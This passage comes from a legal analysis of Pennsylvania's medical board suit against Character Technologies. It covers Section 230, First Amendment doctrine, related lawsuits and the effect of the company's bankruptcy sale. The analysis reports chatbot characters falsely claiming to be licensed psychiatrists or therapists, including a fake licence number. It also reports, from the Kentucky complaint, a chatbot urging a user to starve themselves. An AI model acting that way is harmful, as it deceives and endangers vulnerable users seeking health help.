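*Anderson* is less useful for the description. The judges distinguished videos that TikTok pushed to a user from videos the user searched for, and suggested that TikTok might look more like a repository of other people's content when a user searches. The state's investigator found Emilie by searching for "psychiatry". The Board would have a better argument if it could show that the site also recommended psychiatrist characters to people who had not looked for them. The Florida complaint similarly alleged that purported mental health professionals were among the characters the site recommended most often.

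Not all courts have followed *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. A New York appeals court rejected *Anderson*'s approach later that year in *Patterson v. Meta*, which arose from a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority added that if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. WHP 580's *Appeals Court Allows Social Media Safety Lawsuits To Proceed* (2026) reports an August ruling against Meta and TikTok's claim to immunity, but those lawsuits concern addictive design. None of these cases involves text that a defendant's own model generated.

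The Commonwealth Court does not have to follow the Third Circuit, because only the US Supreme Court can bind Pennsylvania's courts on the meaning of a federal statute. State judges often find federal appeals decisions persuasive, especially local ones, but they could prefer the Fourth Circuit's reading. The Board can reasonably hope to win on the licence number under either reading, since *M.P.* also concerned content that users had posted.

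The New York majority identified a drawback to relying on *Anderson*. If the Board argues that Emilie's words were the company's own speech, the company can more easily argue that the First Amendment protects them.

### What happened in Garcia v. Character Technologies?

The company made free speech its main defence in an earlier Florida lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued that her claims would violate the public's right to receive protected speech. It compared them with failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons and Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News.

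Judge Anne Conway's ruling, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), allowed most of the case to continue. She did not decide who was right, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The 49-page order does not mention Section 230.

Conway agreed with the company on one point that could help it in Pennsylvania. She held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive what characters write. A business can sometimes assert its customers' rights, as a beer seller did in a 1976 Supreme Court case about a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.

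But the right matters only if the characters' output is protected speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. Conway thought the company had not explained how the two were alike. She also drew on an opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to a language model. Some accounts, including the one in Courthouse News, overstate her decision by reporting that she ruled the output was not speech.

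Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks she was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the difficult question is who the speaker is. He also sees why the company emphasised listeners' rights, which let it avoid stating whether it published the words and so preserve its options in other cases. But he thinks avoiding that question also led the company to give up some of its strongest arguments.

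Goldman seems right that the output is speech in the ordinary sense. The Board also has reason not to rely on Conway's doubts. Its case is that the company "held forth" as a doctor because Emilie's words conveyed to people that they were talking to a licensed one. It would be awkward for the Board to argue that those same words expressed nothing.

Garcia took the opposite view. She argued that speech requires an intention to express something, and that the models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported her with a comparison to copyright law, which doesn't protect content that no human created. The comparison is not very close, because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects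 audiences.

Conway's ruling on deception is closer to the Pennsylvania case. Garcia alleged that the site offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and her son had used one described as a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment). Conway held that Garcia had properly alleged deceptive conduct under Florida's consumer law. She noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed those characters were licensed, but the claim survived because Garcia did allege that he believed characters were real.

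That gap would matter less in Pennsylvania, where the Board does not have to prove that a claim misled or injured anyone. Goldman, however, objects that a therapist label sounds "more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services". His objection applies quite well to Emilie's description, but less well to a licence number that a character gives when asked directly about Pennsylvania.

The company tried to get a higher court to consider the speech question early. In its June 2025 motion, it warned that Conway's ruling could affect millions of Americans' access to information through AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). FIRE, a free speech group, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that early decisions about new technologies tend to shape later law. The family replied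 that the questions might be important but would do little to advance the case, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July. She reasoned that the case would continue even if the company won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine the family's factual allegations to decide it (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025). The company and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the characters' output is speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a similar dispute, in which a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University opposes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

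Conway's order does not bind a Pennsylvania court, and it arose from a very different claim. Garcia wanted to hold the company liable for emotional and romantic conversations, which are central to fiction, whereas the Board objects to statements about professional status. A judge could reject Conway's doubts, accept that characters' words are speech, and still decide that the state may prohibit one kind of false statement.

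### How does the First Amendment treat licensing laws?

Calling a law a licensing rule does not exempt it from the First Amendment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law about centres that try to dissuade women from having abortions. The majority refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. But it recognised that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech, as malpractice law and informed consent rules do.

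One part of *NIFLA* could affect the remedy. California also required unlicensed centres to post a notice saying they had no medical licence. The Court blocked the requirement, partly because the state had offered only a hypothetical reason to think women were confused, and partly because the notice was burdensome. An advert might have needed the statement in up to thirteen languages. If the Board asked for a compulsory notice that none of the site's characters has a licence, the company would surely cite this ruling. The Board could answer that California's rule applied whatever a centre had said about itself, whereas a notice here could be required only where a false claim had been made.

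*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) went further in protecting what licensed professionals say. Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, for minors. The Supreme Court ruled 8-1 that the ban, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have applied a stricter test.

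*Chiles* gives the company a useful argument if the Board relies on the claim that Emilie practised medicine. Emilie only wrote text, so forbidding it to mention depression or discuss an assessment would restrict words about health, and the company could argue that the same strict test should apply. But *Chiles* has limits, because Colorado allowed counsellors to express one view about a client's identity and forbade the other, while Pennsylvania's Act requires a licence for diagnosis whatever the diagnosis is.

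*Chiles* helps the company much less against the claim that Emilie presented itself as a doctor. That claim does not depend on any opinion about depression or its treatment. Emilie could have given the same replies about the investigator's mood without claiming to have a licence.

The Supreme Court has treated the truth of a credential as crucial. In *Ibanez v. Florida* (1994), the state disciplined a lawyer for advertising that she was a certified public accountant. She held the accounting licence, and the Court ruled for her because Florida had not shown that her truthful statement misled anyone. Character Technologies cannot make the same argument for PS306189, which the Board alleges is not a valid medical licence number.

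### Is a false licence claim deception or fiction?

False statements have some constitutional protection. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law under which prosecutors had charged him. No opinion won a majority, but six justices agreed that the government could not punish such a lie merely because it was false.

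The company could cite *Alvarez* to argue that Pennsylvania already has a way to expose false claims, because the public can look up doctors' licences. Four of the justices suggested a similar remedy, a government database of medal winners. The company could also point out that the Medical Practice Act requires no proof of harm. Justice Breyer, whose separate opinion supplied two of the six votes, noted that laws against false statements usually require some such proof or cover situations where harm is likely.

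Both points have fairly good answers. Alvarez gained nothing by his lie, and the justices distinguished it from false claims made to obtain money or something else of value. A chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence can persuade someone to disclose symptoms, take advice or put off seeing a real doctor. A depressed person may also be unlikely to check the claim against a registry. The state's interest in who may claim to be a doctor is therefore more concrete than the government's interest in protecting a medal from boasting, although evidence from a real user would strengthen it.

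The Board would have the easiest case if the court treated Emilie's claim as commercial speech, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But that label does not fit perfectly. The company sells subscriptions, but the investigator used a free account and Emilie was not advertising a subscription. Emilie's question about booking an assessment sounds commercial, though there was presumably no assessment to buy. A cautious judge might avoid the label and ask whether a ban on false licence claims is a reasonable response to a real danger.

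The company's better argument is that the statement was not a lie. A novelist who gives a character a medical licence number deceives nobody, even if the number is invalid. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine's parody of an advert, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe having sex with his mother. The jury had found that readers could not reasonably take it as fact, and the magazine had printed a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

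A Georgia court accepted a related argument about a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and the other circumstances. The journalist had access to the real lawsuit and quickly established that ChatGPT's account was wrong.

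These cases help the company, but in both of them readers had strong clues that the statements were false. Falwell's supposed confession was absurd, and the journalist could compare ChatGPT's story with the document it was supposed to summarise. A psychiatrist who trained in London and has a Pennsylvania licence is plausible, so the company would have to rely on the setting, meaning its disclaimers and the fact that people come to the site to talk to invented characters. Dechert's lawyers report that New York's Senate has passed a bill that would stop a chatbot's operator from escaping liability merely by telling users that they are not talking to a human. Pennsylvania's Act has no such provision, so a court could give the disclaimers some weight.

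The users' right to receive speech adds a little to this argument. People who enjoy medical drama have an interest in reading it, and the company may be the only party in court to defend that interest. But one of the Supreme Court's best-known decisions on this right, *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), also involved a licensing board. Consumers won the right to see adverts for prescription drug prices, but the Court made clear that states could still deal with false or misleading advertising. Stopping Emilie from claiming a real state's licence would take very little from users who know it is fictional, and the right to receive that claim is of little use to anyone who doesn't.

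The evidence so far favours the Board's argument about the licence number and the company's argument about the description. The Board's argument would be weaker if the investigator's own character was plainly fictional. The users' right to receive fiction would also be a serious argument against an order that barred every doctor character.

The company could also use Pennsylvania's constitution to oppose an injunction. In *Willing v. Mazzocone* (1978), a woman had marched outside a Philadelphia courthouse wearing a sign that falsely accused her former lawyers of stealing from her. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to allow an injunction against the accusation, even though she was too poor to pay damages. The company could argue that the Board is also asking a court to forbid future speech. The comparison is imperfect, because *Willing* concerned one person's grievance and two lawyers'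 reputations. The Board is enforcing a statute that expressly provides for injunctions, against a type of claim that no chatbot could truthfully make. Still, the case is another reason for the Board to ask for a narrow order.

### What could Kentucky's case add?

Kentucky's lawsuit could produce an earlier ruling on some of the same defences, but Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), dated 7 December, found no court ruling on the allegations in the materials it reviewed.

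Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, filed the five-count suit in state court in January 2026. He seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation and an order barring future "false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair" practices in the design and promotion of Character.AI, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). Most of the allegations concern children, but Coleman also alleges, much as the Board does, that characters calling themselves "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice without any professional degree.

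Coleman filed an unredacted version of the complaint in October. In one exchange in the complaint, a chatbot told a user who was unhappy about their appearance to "starve yourself for a week or two" (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

If the company raises Section 230 there, the Kentucky court may have to decide who provided sentences like that one. Its answer would be directly relevant to PS306189, because in both cases a model generated the words for a character that a user may have designed. A Pennsylvania judge could adopt the Kentucky court's reasoning but would not have to.

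A free speech ruling in one case would be harder to apply to the other. The First Amendment treats dangerous advice, such as telling someone to starve, differently from a false statement of fact, such as claiming to hold a licence. Kentucky can also point to the law's special protection for children. The Board's case is less shocking, but it asks the court to restrict much less speech.

### Personal jurisdiction

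The company is not known to have disputed personal jurisdiction, meaning the Pennsylvania courts' power over it. In Florida, only its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, did so. Conway denied their motions for the time being so that Garcia could gather evidence about their control of the company. The Board has not sued the founders, but Kentucky has, so the issue may come up again there.

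A recent ruling against TikTok suggests that an out-of-state platform would struggle with this defence. According to LEX 18's *Judge clears way for Kentucky AG's TikTok lawsuit to proceed*, a Kentucky judge held that the company's design choices, marketing and commercial conduct were directed at the state's residents. The Board could argue much the same about Character.AI.

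## What does the company's bankruptcy do to the case?

The bankruptcy probably does not stop the Board's suit, because federal law lets states keep enforcing health and safety rules against a bankrupt company. The sale is a bigger problem because, if it closes around 31 December, the only defendant will no longer run the site, and the Board will need to bring the company that does into the case.

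### How the platform came up for sale

The company filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware's federal bankruptcy court on 12 October 2026 (case number 26-11603). It said it wanted "to engage in value-maximizing transactions" and cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Neither account lists the Board's suit as a cause, which is unsurprising because the suit asks for no money.

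A company that sells itself in bankruptcy often starts with a committed bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum for other bidders. Disney took that role on 13 October with an offer of $20 million. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* mentions an earlier agreement between the two companies, dated 18 September. Disney wanted a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, plus certain of the company's legal claims. It did not want the app or the users' chats, so it would not run Emilie or any other character on the site.

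State attorneys general and the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, objected to the bidding rules. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Brendan Shannon indicated at a hearing on 30 October that he would overrule the objections. The court entered the order on 4 November. According to Rijo, an earlier draft would have counted creditors who stayed silent as agreeing to the sale, but the company removed that rule from the final version. Its removal could help the Board a little, because consent is one ground on which a bankruptcy court can cut off somebody's rights in the property.

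On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed a day earlier, as the lead bidder for everything Disney had left out. The buyer offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on "certain specified liabilities" in exchange for the website, the apps, the AI models, the brand, nine patents and the users' accounts and chats (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). The company tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge accepted the bid as the opening offer only on condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

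The company announced the auction result on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, and Disney won its licence for the original $20 million. The cash equals about three months of the company's recent losses, so the new owner will presumably be under pressure to cut costs. Immersive Holdings LLC can buy the platform if the winning deal falls through.

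Neither deal is final. The court had planned to consider them on 3 and 4 December but moved the hearing to 7 and 8 December. Searches up to 6 December found no ruling on either sale.

### What the attorneys general told the bankruptcy court

Two days after the company filed, a coalition of attorneys general gave the court a 28-page notice about the issues any sale would have to address. Official announcements count 40 signatories, which matches the Illinois Attorney General's list of 39 states, including Pennsylvania, and the District of Columbia. A lawyer at the National Association of Attorneys General signed for 36 of the 40, but not for Pennsylvania, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). Pennsylvania's office must therefore have signed separately.

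Bot Mutiny reports that the notice describes the Board's suit as alleging that a character held itself out as a licensed medical doctor. The attorneys general attached the whole petition as an exhibit, along with Kentucky's complaint and a 2024 complaint from Texas. They wrote that they wanted to "put all parties on notice" of the regulatory issues. Anyone who bid for the platform after that would struggle to argue that they didn't know about the Board's case.

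The notice also mentions failed talks between the company and several states. The states had been investigating the company since the 2024 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and they thought they had found a number of possible violations, including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. They tried to negotiate terms but "could not reach agreement" before the company filed for bankruptcy. The talks were about the states' own investigations, and Bot Mutiny's account does not mention the Board as a participant. It is unclear whether Pennsylvania's attorney general took part.

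The attorneys general then listed nine conditions for any buyer. Most concern children or privacy, but one would require the buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. That condition goes well beyond what the Board could get from the Commonwealth Court, because it would apply nationwide, cover professions the Board does not regulate, and remove the characters rather than only stop them from claiming a licence. The states reserved the right to object to any sale, bidding procedure or bankruptcy plan, to ask for a privacy expert, and to bring enforcement actions.

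So far, the attorneys general have had more success with privacy than with false credentials. The company's standard contract for bidders, filed on 5 November, contained none of their nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Later that month, a slightly different coalition, of 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. Pennsylvania was again a member, according to Giella.

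In October, the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) mentioned chatbots posing as "licensed professionals" near the top. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the November objection is instead mostly about what a buyer could do with people's chats, and "physician" characters come up mainly because users confided in them. At a minimum, the states want the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale and to impose conditions that protect users. Those conditions might include removing the doctor characters, but the summary does not mention this.

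The court has since ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent privacy expert, to review any sale of user data, according to a release by North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The company now says it will not transfer accounts of users under 18 to the buyer. Neither step addresses a character that tells an adult it is a psychiatrist.

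### Does the automatic stay stop the Board?

Most lawsuits against a company halt on the day it files for bankruptcy, without a judge's order. This automatic stay, in 11 U.S.C. § 362(a), lets the company sort out its debts in one court and prevents creditors who act quickly from taking assets that should be shared. A parent suing the company for damages, for example, would have to wait or ask the bankruptcy judge for permission to continue.

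Section 362(b)(4) makes an exception when a "governmental unit" is enforcing its "police and regulatory power". The police power is a state's authority to protect people's health, safety and welfare, and licensing doctors is a standard use of it. The Board should also count as a governmental unit, because the Bankruptcy Code's definition includes state departments and agencies, and the petition's caption lists the Commonwealth and the Pennsylvania Department of State alongside the Board.

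Judges use two overlapping tests to decide whether a government's lawsuit fits the exception. Under the pecuniary purpose test, they ask whether the government is mainly protecting the public or its own financial interest in the bankrupt company's property. Under the public policy test, they ask whether it is carrying out public policy or settling private parties' rights. The Third Circuit, whose decisions bind the bankruptcy court in Delaware, applied these tests in *In re Nortel Networks* (2011). It refused the exception for British proceedings that were essentially an attempt to get money for one company's pension plan.

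The Board's suit, by contrast, seems to pass both tests easily. Pennsylvania has no financial interest in Character.AI, and because the petition seeks no money for anyone, there are no private rights to settle either. An order would protect anyone in Pennsylvania who might believe a chatbot's claim to be licensed.

The best precedent, *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), arose from a case in the same state court. Pennsylvania's environmental agency had asked the Commonwealth Court for an injunction to make a bankrupt coal company repair the damage at its mines. The bankruptcy court thought this was an attempt to collect money, which the exception does not allow. The Third Circuit disagreed. Obeying the law usually costs money, and the court held that this expense did not turn the injunction into a money judgment.

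Penn Terra had to pay for work on land it had already damaged, while Character Technologies would only have to stop its characters from claiming to be doctors. Building a filter would cost money, but if an order to restore a strip mine is not a money judgment, an order to filter a chatbot surely isn't one either.

The Board's decision to ask for no money has therefore turned out to be convenient. If it had also asked for civil penalties, it could probably still have established the amount, but it would have had to wait with the other creditors to collect it.

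Even so, the case may not be moving. When a defendant files for bankruptcy, its lawyers normally notify the other courts where it has cases, and a cautious state judge may put a case on hold without examining the exceptions to the stay. The Board would then have to ask the Commonwealth Court to resume the case or get the bankruptcy judge to confirm that the stay does not apply. The company could also ask the bankruptcy judge to pause the case under § 105 of the Bankruptcy Code, which gives the judge a general power to issue orders necessary for the bankruptcy. It would have to show how a suit over false credentials threatened the sale, which would be difficult because there is already a winning bidder.

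### Does the company still have to obey the Act?

Character Technologies must still obey state law during its bankruptcy. A company that keeps running its business in Chapter 11 is called a debtor in possession, and 28 U.S.C. § 959(b) requires it to manage its property according to the valid laws of the state where that property is "situated". Bankruptcy gives the company time to deal with its debts, but if a character has told somebody in Pittsburgh since 12 October that it has a medical licence, the company cannot use the bankruptcy as an excuse.

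The word "situated" leaves some room for argument, since Congress was thinking of things like railways and factories. The company's office is in California and its servers could be anywhere, so its lawyers could argue that § 959(b) requires it to follow California's law and not Pennsylvania's. They would gain very little, because the Board's case depends on the Medical Practice Act, which applies in Pennsylvania regardless of § 959(b), and nothing in the Bankruptcy Code suspends it. California's AB 489 also forbids false licence claims by chatbots.

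### Would the buyer take the platform free of the Board's claim?

The buyer could probably escape responsibility for what Emilie told the investigator, but not for what the characters say after it takes over.

In a free-and-clear sale under § 363(f), the buyer gets the property without other people's "interests" in it. The Third Circuit has read "interests" to cover much more than mortgages and liens. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), it let American Airlines buy TWA's assets free of employees' discrimination claims, over the objection of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. American also did not have to honour travel vouchers that TWA had promised to flight attendants to settle an earlier discrimination case. So a claim does not survive a sale just because a government agency is involved.

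Smirks and Pangs has tried to get similar protection. Its contract of 16 November requires a court order finding that it has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The order also must not impose obligations on the buyer without its agreement. These terms come from the $10 million version of the deal, and the parties may have changed them at the auction. If they remain, "any user interactions" would plainly include the investigator's chat with Emilie, and the Board would be unlikely to get a penalty from the buyer for that chat.

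But the Board wants the conduct to stop and isn't asking for a penalty. Courts treat a duty to stop doing something differently from a debt.

In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that William Kovacs's duty to clean up a hazardous waste site had become a debt, which bankruptcy could wipe out. Kovacs ran the company that had the site, in Ohio, and a state court had ordered him to clean it up. When he failed to do so, the state had a receiver take over the site and his assets. Kovacs then filed for bankruptcy. By then he could not clean up the site himself, and the state wanted only money from him to pay for the work. The Court said it was not deciding whether bankruptcy could also wipe out the order's ban on further pollution. It added that anyone in possession of the site would have to obey Ohio's environmental laws.

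*In re Torwico Electronics* (1993) concerned an obligation that had not turned into a debt. Torwico had left hazardous waste at a factory site in New Jersey, and the state wanted the company to clean it up. New Jersey had missed the deadline for filing claims in Torwico's bankruptcy, but the Third Circuit held that this did not matter because the state had no right to payment. It could only insist that Torwico deal with a hazard that was still there.

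The Board's position is stronger than New Jersey's was. Torwico had already moved out and had to spend money on past pollution, whereas the Board only wants whoever runs Character.AI to stop making false claims in future. The company might argue that a breach does lead to a right to payment, because the Medical Practice Act also provides for fines. But a fine punishes a past violation, and paying it doesn't entitle anyone to keep claiming to be a doctor.

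The same reasoning applies to Smirks and Pangs once it owns the site. If one of its characters tells a user in January that it is licensed in Pennsylvania, that is the new owner's conduct, and no legal claim over it existed in December for the sale to cut off. The federal appeals court in New York ruled similarly in the General Motors case, *In re Motors Liquidation* (2016), holding that the sale order did not cover claims based on the new company's own later conduct. That decision does not bind judges in Delaware or Pennsylvania, but it would be strange if they disagreed, because a bankruptcy sale could then create a chatbot company permanently exempt from medical licensing law.

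Old chats are a harder case because the company says users will keep their chat histories. Somebody who talked to a doctor character in November could reopen the conversation in January and read the same false claim on the new owner's site. The buyer would call this a user interaction from before closing, while the Board would say that the buyer is showing the claim to people now. The buyer could even try a Section 230 defense, since another company's model generated the words. It could avoid the dispute by adding a notice to old chats with such characters, though nobody has reported a plan to do so.

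The clause about obligations that the buyer has not agreed to cannot repeal a Pennsylvania statute, so it should worry the Board less than it might seem to. It limits what the bankruptcy judge can write into the sale order if he wants the deal to close on those terms. In practice, this makes it harder for the attorneys general to get a requirement to remove doctor characters into the order.

Sale orders in large bankruptcies often include a paragraph confirming that nothing in the order prevents a government from enforcing its police power against the buyer as the new owner. The Board would want that paragraph here. Without it, the buyer could respond to a new suit by arguing in the bankruptcy court that the sale order protects it. The Board would probably win that argument, but only after a delay. The judge had signed neither sale order by 6 December, so it is too early to say how the final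 wording will affect regulators. The order for Disney's licence matters much less to the Board, because Disney is not taking over the characters.

### Would the Board have to sue the buyer?

If the Commonwealth Court ruled against Character Technologies in February, an order to stop its chatbots from claiming to be doctors would have no practical effect, because the company would have no chatbots. Smirks and Pangs is not a party to the Pennsylvania case, and the Board has no existing order that could follow the platform to a new owner.

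The Board could ask the court for permission to amend its petition and add the buyer, or it could file a new case. Amending would keep whatever progress the parties have made. A new case might be simpler, because the Board would need new facts anyway. Under § 422.38, the court has to find that the person it is restraining engaged in unlawful practice, and everything in the current petition happened before the buyer owned the site, so an investigator would need to talk to the characters again after the sale closes.

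If the characters still claim licences, the Board would have new evidence against Smirks and Pangs, which knew about the problem when it bought the site. The attorneys general notified it. According to Bot Mutiny, the states also say that the only employee the contract requires it to hire is Character Technologies' top lawyer, who presumably knows the Pennsylvania case well. If the characters have stopped making such claims, the Board might reasonably decide not to sue anyone.

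The new owner may find it hard to fix the problem even if it wants to. Disney has said it will hire most of the company's workforce, as Harrison Dupré reports, so many of the people who understand the models may be leaving. Smirks and Pangs could hire its own engineers or pay a contractor, but that would add to the costs of a business that was already losing money.

The fate of the original case is less clear. Pennsylvania courts usually dismiss a case as moot when a ruling would have no practical effect. They make exceptions for questions of great public importance and for problems likely to recur but end before a court can review them. The Board could make a decent argument for either exception, since a ruling on whether a company "holds forth" through its chatbot would matter to every other role-playing site. But a company with no business left has little reason to pay lawyers to defend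 the case, and a ruling made without a proper defense would carry less weight with other judges.

The Board could also ask the company to preserve its records before the sale closes, or ask the bankruptcy court to require it. Those records should show the full conversation with the investigator, any warnings that appeared in it, and any instructions Emilie's creator wrote. They would normally go to the buyer with the platform, but the company says it will not transfer data associated with accounts registered to people under 18. This could affect the evidence if the creator registered as under 18. Nobody has reported the creator's age.

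All this assumes the judge approves the sale. If he rejects Smirks and Pangs but accepts Immersive Holdings, the Board would face the same questions with a different buyer. If no one buys the platform and the company shuts it down, the court will have no characters left to restrain, and Pennsylvania would need a case against another company to get an answer about chatbots and the Medical Practice Act.
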